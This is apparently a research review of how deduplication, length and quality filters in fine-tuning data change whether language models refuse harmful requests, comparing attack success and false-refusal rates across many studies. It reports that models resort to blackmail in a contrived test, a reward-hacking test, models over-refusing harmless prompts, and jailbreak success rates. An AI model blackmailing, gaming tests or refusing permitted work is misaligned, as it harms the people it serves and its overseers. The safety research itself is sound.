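A minimum-length filter removes refusals that give no reason and tends to keep those that give one, which may be the better ones to keep. For example, a 20-word minimum deletes the seven-word refusal "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", along with "Yes", "Paris" and every other short answer. It would probably keep a refusal with two sentences of explanation.

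Some filters check the length of the question as well. Bekbayev and colleagues dropped messages with short inputs, which in their experience rarely contained anything informative. They also dropped whole chats with few tokens per message, which they found were mostly nonsense or plain numbers. But a short request for something dangerous, followed by a stock refusal, can have equally few tokens per message, so this filter could remove it too.

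Removing short requests from the training data may make a model less likely to learn to refuse them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two models trained to decline political requests, one of them on data with controlled lengths. That model refused more often at every prompt length. The difference was largest for short prompts and smaller for prompts of more than 15 words, which the uncontrolled data covered better. The effect of length was secondary in that work, and political requests are not the same as dangerous ones.

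Other researchers have kept only the longest answers, a much stricter filter than a minimum length. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, used as judges, rated the resulting model's answers above those of rival models, even after the researchers adjusted the rivals to write at similar length. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) also supports choosing long answers. In 33 of the 50 pairs checked, both answers met the request about equally well, but GPT-4 and the human annotator rated the more detailed one higher.

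Such comparisons measure how much a judge likes an answer, so they can't show whether a model still declines dangerous requests. Selecting long answers may weaken this behaviour. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 70% of the instructions with long answers centred on the verbs "write", "generate", "create" and "compose". A corpus selected this way consists largely of writing tasks, and few refusals are long enough to be selected over an essay.

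The best measurement of how length affects safety comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder to pick a small, varied set of safety examples from a large one. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's activations into many separate features, most of which people can interpret. For example, one feature responds to biological weapons and another to legal questions about copyright.

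Li and colleagues first identified the features related to safety. If a feature responds to a share *p* of the prompts in a safety dataset and a share *q* of the prompts in Alpaca, its score is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive score means that the feature is more common in safety data. Next, they selected prompts one at a time, always taking the one that added the most safety features not yet covered.

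Long prompts activate more features, so this rule selects them more often. Li and colleagues also tried a second version, which divides the number of new features by the number of words. They used each rule to choose 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, a public safety dataset, and trained a Llama 3.1 model that could already follow instructions but had no safety training. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

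| Test | 1,200 chosen at random | Most new features (favours long prompts) | Most new features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 1.7% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| S-Eval, plain requests | 8.0% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| SALAD-Bench, plain requests | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| S-Eval, jailbreaks | 24.3% | 16.9% | 17.3% |
| SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks | 19.7% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak-Distillation | 21.3% | 17.4% | 16.8% |

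Preferring long prompts made the model safer against jailbreaks, which tend to be long, but less safe on plain requests than random selection did. Dividing by length removed that weakness and kept nearly all of the gain on jailbreaks. The result shows that a length preference can change which dangerous requests a model refuses, even when the number of safety examples stays the same. It doesn't show what a minimum answer length would do to a general corpus, because the rule was applied to prompts in a dataset containing only safety examples.

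### Quality scores

Many quality filters use a language model to score answers, and most of these models score mainly for helpfulness. A stock refusal doesn't help the user, so it will tend to score low, as it does on OpenAI's helpfulness scale for safe completions. These filters can remove most of a dataset. Li and colleagues cite AlpaGasus, which used ChatGPT to cut Alpaca from 52,000 examples to 9,000.

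A score that includes safety can still rank terse refusals low. Zhang and colleagues intended this when they chose answers for preference training. They gave each candidate a helpfulness score *r* and a harm score *c*, which is negative for safe answers, and took the safe candidate with the lowest product *rc*. For example, an answer that explains the danger and suggests an alternative might have *r* = 2 and *c* = −3, which gives a product of −6. A flat refusal might be safer, with *c* = −5, but unhelpful, with *r* = −1. Its product would be +5, so the rule would choose the first answer.

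Compared with training on the dataset's original preference pairs, the rule cut the share of harmful answers from 7.6% to 3.5% for one model and from 66.3% to 58.1% for another. For the third, the share was close to zero either way. But the rule chose among 50 answers to the same request, so it dropped a flat refusal to a dangerous request only when a better safe answer could replace it. A filter that ranks a whole corpus compares that refusal with answers to unrelated requests, such as a good soup recipe. If the refusal ranks too low, the filter removes the dangerous request along with it and adds no replacement.

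Filters that score answers with a formula can either remove refusals or keep them, depending on the formula. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of a Llama 3 8B model on several kinds of answer to the same four harmful prompts. The loss was 6.74 for a fixed refusal, 4.30 for a fixed refusal with an explanation and 1.23 for answers written for each request. The model therefore assigned the fixed refusal a very low probability. A filter that removes improbable answers would delete it early, whereas one that keeps the answers with the highest loss, a method that Ivison and colleagues tested, would tend to keep it. Four prompts are too few to predict what happens in a real corpus, but they show why it is hard to tell from the label "quality filter" what will happen to refusals.

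### How the losses add up

Developers usually run several filters in a row, and together these can remove many refusals even if no filter targets them. For example, suppose a corpus has 1,500 refusals, of which 900 share one answer and the other 600 are all different. Deduplication by answer keeps one of the 900, which leaves 601 refusals. If a minimum-length filter then removes half of these, about 300 are left.

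Deduplicating whole chats might not help much. Nearly all of the 1,500 refusals would survive that step, but the 900 identical answers are all the same length, so the length filter deletes all of them if they fall below the minimum. If it also deletes half of the other 600, about 300 refusals again remain in the corpus.

In either case, filtering removes four-fifths of the refusals without using a phrase list. If the filters also removed a tenth of the other rows, refusals would fall from 3% of the corpus to about 0.7%. Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that a model's safety changes fastest when there are a few hundred safety examples, so a loss of this size could matter a lot or fairly little. A developer can measure the loss by counting refusals before and after each filter, preferably with a classifier that also recognises refusals without stock phrases.

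### When pruning does little harm

Safety data can remain effective after large cuts if enough of it is left. Li and colleagues trained models on three full safety datasets and on 2,400 random examples from each. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers across the six tests for the Llama 3.1 model described above and the base model Qwen3.5 9B.

| Safety dataset | Llama, full dataset | Llama, 2,400 examples | Qwen, full dataset | Qwen, 2,400 examples |
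|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Core (26,000 examples) | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 10.8% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 10.2% |

In four of the six comparisons, deleting between 87% and 99% of the examples raised the average rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were TRIDENT-Edge with Qwen, where the rate nearly doubled, and WildJailbreak with Llama, where it rose by seven points. These results suggest that dedicated safety datasets can often be pruned heavily with little loss of safety. They are less reassuring about cleaning a general corpus, because 2,400 safety examples is more than many general corpora contain before any filtering.

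Li and colleagues' dataset, Less is Safer, also has 2,400 examples. Half are safety examples chosen by the features-per-word rule. The other half are harmless requests that look dangerous. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote each of these until a separate safety classifier flagged it, and checked that it was still harmless. The paper says this small dataset outperforms the much larger ones overall, as measured by an F1 score that combines safety with false refusals. Llama gave more unsafe answers when trained on it than when trained on all of TRIDENT-Edge (4.4% vs. 2.0%), but far fewer false refusals (27.7% vs. 49.2%). The same was true of Qwen, with more unsafe answers (9.7% vs. 2.8%) and fewer false refusals (15.9% vs. 40.4%).

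The selection rule does not seem to have caused the loss of safety. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,400 selected safety examples and no harmless look-alikes, only 2.1% of its answers were unsafe, about the same as with the full dataset, but its false refusal rate was 56.5%. Including the look-alikes reduced false refusals but made the model somewhat less safe.

If a filter leaves only one wording for refusals, the model might learn less from them. Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) tested a similar case in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*. They collected harmful texts, such as hate speech and descriptions of crimes, and trained a model to write an instruction that each text might answer. Each harmful text became the worse answer in a preference pair. For the better answer, one version of the dataset used GPT-4's response to the instruction, and the other always used "Sorry, but I can't assist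 with that".

They trained an Alpaca model on each version, using 4,500 safety pairs and 4,500 helpfulness pairs, first with SFT and then with DPO. GPT-4 judged 95.0% of answers harmless from the model trained on the fixed apology and 85.9% from the one trained on GPT-4's varied answers. With Claude 3 as the judge, the figures were 93.7% and 81.6%. The two models did about equally well in conversation, scoring 4.63 and 4.78 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

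Training on 4,500 copies of a one-sentence apology made a model safer than training on varied answers from GPT-4, a much stronger model. Almost all of the difference came from one of the three test sets, made of held-out instructions from the same pipeline, where the fixed apology scored 96.7% and the varied answers 73.0%. GPT-4 scored only 59.7% on that set, so its own answers to this kind of request were often unsafe. Shi and colleagues suggest that some of GPT-4's harmful answers got through their checks, and that its attempts to answer malicious requests safely taught the model that such requests were acceptable. The comparison is therefore partly between clean and contaminated data, not just between uniform and varied wording.

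After SFT alone, the model trained on GPT-4's answers was harmless 68.8% of the time, so much of its safety came from DPO. Shi and colleagues don't report this figure for the model trained on the fixed apology. They also didn't test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where Kim and Kim found that a fixed apology does the most damage.

Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result with SFT alone. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with either a refusal from a stock list or an explanation of why the request was harmful. The share of harmful answers on AdvBench was 49% with stock refusals and 29% with explanations for Qwen2.5 7B, 24% and 11% for Mistral 7B, and 42% and 35% for Llama 3 8B. The models trained on stock refusals were still less safe after training on another 10,000 ordinary examples. Uniform refusals are clearly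 better than none, but *SAFER-INSTRUCT* is not enough to show that a filter can remove varied refusals without making the model less safe.

Deduplication can also remove useful safety examples. A script that compares only the answers would reduce the 4,500 apologies in Shi and colleagues' more effective dataset to one.

### The missing ablations

None of these studies applies deduplication, a length limit or a quality filter to a general corpus that contains refusals, retrains the model and measures its safety. The effect of these filters on safety therefore has to be inferred from what they delete. Keyword filters are better understood because of the Tulu2Mix experiment.

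*GR-SAP* comes closest to such an ablation, though it tests filters only on safety data. Safety examples made up 10% of the data for each of five ordinary fine-tuning tasks, and each model generated its own safety requests and answers. The researchers added filters one at a time. The first dropped the requests with the highest and lowest 5% of perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. The second dropped requests with nearly identical embeddings, and the third dropped off-topic requests. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers.

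| Safety examples in the mix | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Unfiltered | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| Extreme perplexity removed | 0.54% | 5.72% |
| Near-duplicates also removed | 0.55% | 6.24% |
| Off-topic requests also removed | 0.57% | 5.99% |
| Unsafe answers also deleted | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Unsafe answers replaced with refusals instead | 0.50% | 0.58% |

Deduplication made no difference to OLMo 2 and may have made Llama 3 slightly worse, since Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose on four of the five tasks. The OLMo 2 result is more informative because the safety examples had cut that model's harmful answers by about two-fifths, and filtering preserved that benefit. Llama 3 got very little protection from the unfiltered examples, so filtering had little protection to remove.

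The test is lenient in two ways. The filters compared only the requests, so examples with different dangerous requests could all stay in the data even if they shared the same refusal. The researchers also restored safety examples to 10% of the mix after every step, replacing any that the filters had removed. A developer cleaning a general corpus normally doesn't add refusals back afterwards.

The last two rows show a much larger effect, which depends on how the researchers handled answers that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe. Deleting those examples, as an ordinary quality filter would, lowered Llama 3's rate of harmful answers by one percentage point. Asking the model to refuse the same requests, and training it on the refusals, lowered the rate by more than five points. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the difficulty of these requests, which the model had got wrong.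 A filter that deletes a bad answer also deletes the request, so the model can't learn a better response from that example.

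## Whether a behaviour persists when its examples are removed

People who delete refusals from fine-tuning data and people who keep them both assume that a model loses a behaviour when examples of it are removed. The Tulu2Mix experiment, in which attack success nearly tripled, supports this assumption. But researchers who tried to filter out other behaviours have often failed, even after deleting far more examples than the ones that openly showed the behaviour. If refusals were equally persistent, removing examples of them would harm safety less than critics fear, but would also do less to make the model helpful.

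### Changing the answers or dropping the prompts

Google DeepMind published a detailed study of these failures in June 2026. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, also from Google DeepMind, had traced most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to pretraining and SFT, which made SFT a natural place to look. The researchers chose three behaviours that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT but Olmo 3 does not. Gemini often expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise documents dated 2026. It resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Its replies express negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

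The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers to them. One set was the original Olmo data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher, the model that wrote the training answers. Both appeared after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on the original Olmo answers to the same prompts. With the newly generated answers, students tended to score higher on a behaviour when their teachers did, but the relationship was loose. The students showed less date confusion but more blackmail than their teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts, whichever teacher wrote the answers.

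Next, the researchers looked for the prompts responsible. They picked out 734 prompts where either Gemini's answer or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and 540 where either answer involved role-play. For each set, they tried swapping the answers and dropping the prompts. The table summarises the results for date mentions and date confusion, and for role-play and blackmail.

| Chosen prompts (5–7% of the data) | All other prompts | Does the behaviour appear? |
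|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo answers | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo answers | No |
| Olmo answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Changing the answers to a small share of the prompts could thus introduce or remove the behaviour, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The SFT loss suggests why. Let *x* be a chosen prompt, *y* Gemini's answer, *y*′ the Olmo answer and *R*(θ) the loss on the rest of the data. Ignoring the averaging, the three versions of the corpus have these losses:

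$$\text{kept: } R(\theta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\qquad \text{dropped: } R(\theta)\qquad \text{swapped: } R(\theta)-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

If Gemini's other answers already make *y* likely, the term for *y* is small, so deleting *y* changes little. Replacing *y* with *y*′ adds a term that stays large until the model has moved towards *y*′. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise note that replacement updates the model more than deletion does.

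Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the blackmail experiment with open models. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmails almost every time in one version of the test. Fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model, on Gemma's answers to 20,000 Olmo prompts raised its blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. When the 844 prompts related to role-play were deleted, the rate was 26.2%. When those prompts were kept but the answers came from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails, the rate was 8.7%. However, the same Gemma answers produced almost no blackmail in a Qwen base model, so a teacher's behaviour doesn't always transfer.

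A behaviour can also appear when the data contains almost no examples of it. Conmy trained a small Llama base model on general answers from a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 answers as sensitive for China, and Conmy deleted them. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts in the test, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5%, whereas adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. Filtering out the obvious topic did not prevent the transfer, and other political content may have contributed to it.

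In a Google DeepMind experiment, either Gemini's answer or the Olmo answer was a refusal for 89 of the 10,000 prompts, and all 89 came from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix. Training on Gemini's answers to those 89 prompts and Olmo answers to all the others increased blackmail. So fewer than 1% of the examples affected a behaviour that has no obvious connection with refusing, which is a reason for care when replacing one teacher's refusals with another's. But the effect wasn't specific to refusals, since almost every subset of Gemini's answers that the researchers tried also affected blackmail. They also singled out WildGuardMix after an earlier experiment had suggested that it mattered, so chance may have exaggerated the effect.

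These experiments tried to remove unwanted behaviours. Google DeepMind's researchers also identified 210 prompts that either model refused to answer, but they used them to study date confusion and blackmail and did not report how often the resulting models refused. Their findings may also apply to refusals, but this is an inference. If they do, a student trained on a cautious teacher's answers would stay cautious after a developer deletes the refusals, because the remaining answers would also pass on the caution.

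### Seven explanations for failed filtering

Google DeepMind's researchers considered seven explanations. Their experiments weaken several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Why filtering would fail | Bearing of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the behaviour, and the model generalises from them to stronger ones | Still possible |
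| Subliminal learning | A student that starts from the same model as its teacher picks up the teacher's traits from unrelated data | Weakened, because Gemini 3 Flash and its teacher start from different models |
| A persona known from pretraining | Some examples teach the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what pretraining taught it about Gemini | Weakened in its simple form, because the three behaviours responded differently |
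| A persona inferred from SFT | The remaining answers fit an assistant that also shows the behaviour | Still possible, with mild support |
| Gaps in the prompts | The SFT prompts don't settle how to act in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, because changing only the answers changed the behaviour; possible for negative emotion |
| Misleading prompts | The selection of prompts causes the behaviour, even with ideal answers | Weakened for the same reason; possible for negative emotion |
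| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would bring out the behaviour | Weakened, because training on the Olmo answers did not |

The mild support for an inferred persona comes from runs in which the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as expected if each answer gave the model slightly more evidence about what kind of assistant to be. Blackmail rose less regularly, and fewer Gemini answers were enough to raise it. A smooth rise would also be expected if the behaviour came from many mild examples, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two remaining explanations.

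In Anthropic's experiments on subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait produced number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning. Researchers filtered out every reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student, which had the same starting model as the teacher, acquired the trait anyway. The effect depends on this shared starting model. Most developers who copy answers from a commercial chatbot are training a different base model, so subliminal learning is unlikely to preserve refusals for them.

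Conmy tested two of the other explanations on negative emotion, using Gemma 3 27B as the teacher and a Qwen base model as the student. Removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but its replies were just as negative, so the negativity did not come simply from the student recognising its teacher. Conmy also combined several passes of an automatic judge to catch examples that one pass had missed. This deleted 1,988 answers instead of 1,011 but lowered the average score for negative emotion only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, which is within the variation between training runs. A few overlooked examples are therefore unlikely to explain the negativity, but faint signs of it spread over thousands of answers could.

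A behaviour can also persist in preference training after its examples are removed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that filtering out the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for a model's tendency to agree with users did not reduce that tendency. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 examples with the same filtering method reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Some behaviours are evidently easier to filter out than others, so refusals need to be tested separately.

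### Refusal as the exception

Rosser and Lee ran the most direct test in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a pre-SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its SFT data, training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They then studied seven behaviours that differed between the original and fine-tuned models, including using bold text, telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an argument, and refusing harmful requests while trying to redirect the user.

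For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. They tried several ranking methods, including a language model that read every example and a classifier trained on the model's activations. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model. For comparison, they trained another model after deleting the same number of examples at random, a control that most studies of refusals lack.

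Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted deletion reliably reduced more than random deletion did. By contrast, deleting the 10% of examples most associated with the phrase "your feelings are valid" did not make the model use it less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" alongside a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

Rosser and Lee also trained the model on coding problems alone. This data contained no conversations about feelings or politics, yet the other behaviours still appeared to some degree. Refusal did not increase at all. When they added back the examples their methods had most strongly linked to refusal, the model refused again, and more often than the one trained on the full sample minus its top-ranked 10%. So this model learned to refuse mainly from the refusals in the SFT data.

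Rosser and Lee attribute this to the large amount of assistant-like text Olmo 3 sees before SFT. Its developers end pretraining with 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Most of the behaviours may already belong to an assistant persona that any SFT data can bring out, whereas the model learns refusal from SFT itself. But the late pretraining data includes data from Tülu 3, whose SFT corpus has many refusals, so the model may have seen refusals before SFT too. Rosser and Lee don't say whether the Olmo developers left them out.

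The shortened training is a limitation. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses passed a test for usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. Each behaviour also had only 100 test questions. Still, the experiment has the right control and measures refusal itself, so it is better evidence about deleting refusals than the studies of blackmail and date confusion.

### Deleting and rewriting the same examples

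Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deletion with rewriting for admissions of ignorance. They chose the examples with influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. For an example *z* with loss ℓ and a behaviour measured by *f*, the estimate is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)$$

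The last factor is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and adjusts for how easily the parameters move in each direction. The first factor converts the resulting parameter change into a change in *f*, which here is the average log-probability of suitable admissions of ignorance.

In one study, researchers picked the 2.5% of supervised fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest scores for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers as admissions of ignorance made the models decline more unanswerable questions,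 and rewriting them as confident answers made the models decline fewer. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. Luo and colleagues report the same contrast for safety refusals.

Rosser and Lee, by contrast, did reduce refusal by deleting examples, but they deleted at least four times as large a share of the data, and the method of choosing examples may matter even more. They checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 harmless conversations and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The model trained on the whole mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting half of the data at random lowered this to 13.9%. Influence functions, with the same approximation Luo and colleagues used, lowered it only slightly further, to 12.2%, but the language-model judge found 97% of the bad examples and lowered the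 rate to zero.

Luo and colleagues' weak results from deletion may therefore be partly due to an unsuitable method for choosing what to delete. That can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting the same examples worked well. Rewriting answers seems more effective than deleting them for changing how often a model refuses. *GR-SAP* also found that replacing unsafe answers with refusals worked better than deleting the examples.

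### Refusals in base models

After a developer deletes refusals from the fine-tuning data, the model depends more on what it learned before SFT. Some base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. Yu, Huang and colleagues (*SafeEvo*, 2026) measured this in three models, using harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. They then searched each model for a group of less than 1% of its neurons that could produce refusals by itself, and measured attack success on HarmBench with and without that group.

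| Base model | BeaverTails prompts refused | HarmBench attack success | Attack success with the group disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.0% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.2% | 32.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | 42.1% | 88.1% |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised attack success much less. The base models' refusals therefore depend on a specific mechanism and aren't just failures to produce a sensible answer.

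These may not be base models in the strict sense of having learned only from ordinary text. The developers of Qwen2, the predecessor of the Qwen model in the table, included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining corpus. Olmo 3's late pretraining data also includes material made for SFT, and web pages collected since 2022 contain a lot of chatbot output. A "base" model may have learned to refuse from the same kind of example that a developer later removes. People also turn down requests in ordinary writing, so some refusals could have come from there. The figures in the table don't show which of these sources the refusals came from.

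How often a base model refuses also depends on the prompt. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested short openings for an Olmo base model's answers. Opening with "I'm sorry" or similar words made the model refuse both unsafe and safe requests, including harmless ones about stopping a Python process. Opening with "Okay" after a paragraph break made its refusals more selective, like those of the fine-tuned Olmo models, and only 0.2% of its answers to unsafe requests were harmful. When "Okay" followed a space instead, 42.4% were harmful. This difference may explain why Rosser and Lee saw no increase in refusals when they started Olmo's reasoning with "Okay". The ability is too sensitive to formatting for a developer to rely on, but its existence suggests that a few SFT examples could bring it out reliably.

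### Removing a third of the refusals from a small dataset

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, report that removing some refusals from their dataset improved Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a model that had already been through safety training. The dataset had 100 harmful requests with refusals, taken from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, and 100 harmless requests with ordinary answers, taken from Alpaca.

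To choose what to remove, they first built a simple statistical model of when Llama refuses. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract 75 interpretable features from Llama's activations. From these they predicted *Y*, the log-probability that its answer begins with "I can't", using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. With *X* holding the features for each test prompt, the weights are

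$$W = (X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

For each of the 200 examples, they trained Llama for a single step and estimated how *W* changed. Training on a refusal of a request for violence should strengthen the link between the features for violence and refusing. If it instead affects unrelated features, Llama may learn the wrong association. The regression is only a rough guide, since its predictions of whether Llama would refuse were 64–70% accurate.

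The researchers used these results to make two smaller datasets. For the first, an automatic rule removed 47 refusals and 39 harmless examples. For the second, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusals whose effects looked wrong, and removed the 34 for which none of the ten most affected features was both relevant and moving in the right direction. This targeted removal left 66 of the 100 refusals.

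Habibi and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused, and precision is the share of refused prompts that were harmful. Together, these give the number of harmless prompts the model refused.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusals as a share of the data | Recall | Precision | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
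| None | – | 0.740 | 0.949 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 50% | 0.970 | 0.719 | 38 |
| 86 removed by the automatic rule | 46% | 0.960 | 0.727 | 36 |
| 34 refusals removed after review | 40% | 0.960 | 0.774 | 28 |

With a third of the refusals removed from the fine-tuning data, the model refused one fewer harmful prompt and ten fewer harmless ones. The drop in false refusals is about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. On a larger set of 5,000 prompts, scored by the probability of "I can't", precision rose from 0.768 to 0.819 but recall fell from 0.983 to 0.942, so the removal may have made the model slightly less safe.

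The statistical model may have had little to do with the improvement. False refusals fell along with the share of refusals in the data, and removing 34 refusals at random would have lowered that share just as much. Habibi and colleagues did not test random removal, trained each version only once, and used overlapping prompts for selection and testing. They call the result preliminary. It is decent evidence that the language model didn't need all 100 refusals, but weak evidence that their method finds the right ones to remove.

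### Why deletion did more damage in Tulu2Mix

Much of the contrast with Tulu2Mix comes from the starting models. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct refused 74 of the 100 harmful prompts before Habibi and colleagues trained it, so it already had safety training that could survive even a dataset with no refusals. The WildTeaming researchers started with the Llama 2 7B base model, which had to learn from their corpus how an assistant responds to dangerous requests. Rosser and Lee also started with a model that had not been through SFT, and they too found that deleting examples reduced refusal.

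The two filters also left very different numbers of refusals in the data. Habibi and colleagues kept 66 refusals among 166 examples, or 40%. The WildTeaming filter was meant to remove every refusal, and any that its phrase list missed were probably a tiny share of the remaining data. Because a few hundred refusals can make a model much safer, a developer who has many can probably remove a third of them without much effect on safety, but probably not nearly all of them.

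The effect of who wrote the remaining answers is harder to assess. When Google DeepMind's researchers dropped prompts from the Gemini data, all the remaining answers still came from Gemini. In Tulu2Mix, human-written answers diluted any caution conveyed by the chatbots' ordinary answers. Ordinary answers can apparently convey some caution, as those in Zhao and colleagues' general data did, but that data included reasoning about consequences, which most of Tulu2Mix lacks.

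But Tulu2Mix still contained many chatbot answers after the filtering, and the model trained on it fulfilled most of HarmBench's direct requests. If caution spread through a teacher's ordinary answers as readily as blackmail and date confusion seem to, the model should have refused more of those requests. Google DeepMind's 210 refusal prompts offer a way to check this in a corpus with a single cautious teacher. The test is how often the student refuses harmful requests after the researchers drop those prompts, and after they swap in another teacher's answers.

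## Whether later training can restore what cleaning removed

Stripping refusals from a corpus and adding alignment separately works only if later training can replace what the filter removed. A developer might run another round of SFT on safety examples, or rely on the preference training and reinforcement learning that usually follow SFT. There is good evidence that a dedicated round of SFT can work. General preference training has been much less successful, and sometimes removes refusals that SFT taught.

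### Gemini after SFT alone

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported a test of how much the later training stages contribute to Gemini's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data and compared them with the production models.

The safety tests measured unsafe answers to harmful prompts and false refusals. Another test measured reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. The model had to speed up a program, and a script it could not edit timed the result. The researchers also used a set of ethical dilemmas and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. To their surprise, the models with SFT alone scored much like the production models on all of these.

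They caution that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. For current versions, they conclude that SFT is a high-leverage place to intervene. If later stages leave safety roughly where SFT put it, the finished model may lack any refusals that a filter removed from the SFT data.

The comparison doesn't quite prove this. Gemini presumably learns to refuse from its SFT data, so the later stages had little to restore. They might do more for a model trained on SFT data with the refusals removed, but Google DeepMind did not train one.

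### Why preference training often changes little

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found a similar split between training stages for opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. SFT on WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. They suggest that WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which favoured neutral answers that resemble refusals.

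Preference training on UltraFeedback, a public dataset, then changed stances much less. With DPO, no stance on the three reported topics moved by more than 0.13. Another method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, so the size of the change depends somewhat on the method.

The DPO loss helps explain this. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, it is

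$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p*₀ is the model before preference training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both answers take the same stance, making one more likely and the other less likely has little effect on the model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in standard datasets often take similar stances. When they built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training could change the model's values substantially.

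The study measured opinions, but the same reasoning should apply to refusals. A preference dataset in which no pair includes a refusal gives the model almost no training signal to start refusing.

### Three failed attempts with Manacá

Even pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer may not be enough. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (October 2026) describes a model that refused only about 1–3% of harmful requests after general SFT, much like a model whose corpus had lost its refusals. Three attempts at DPO across two generations of the model failed to make it safe.

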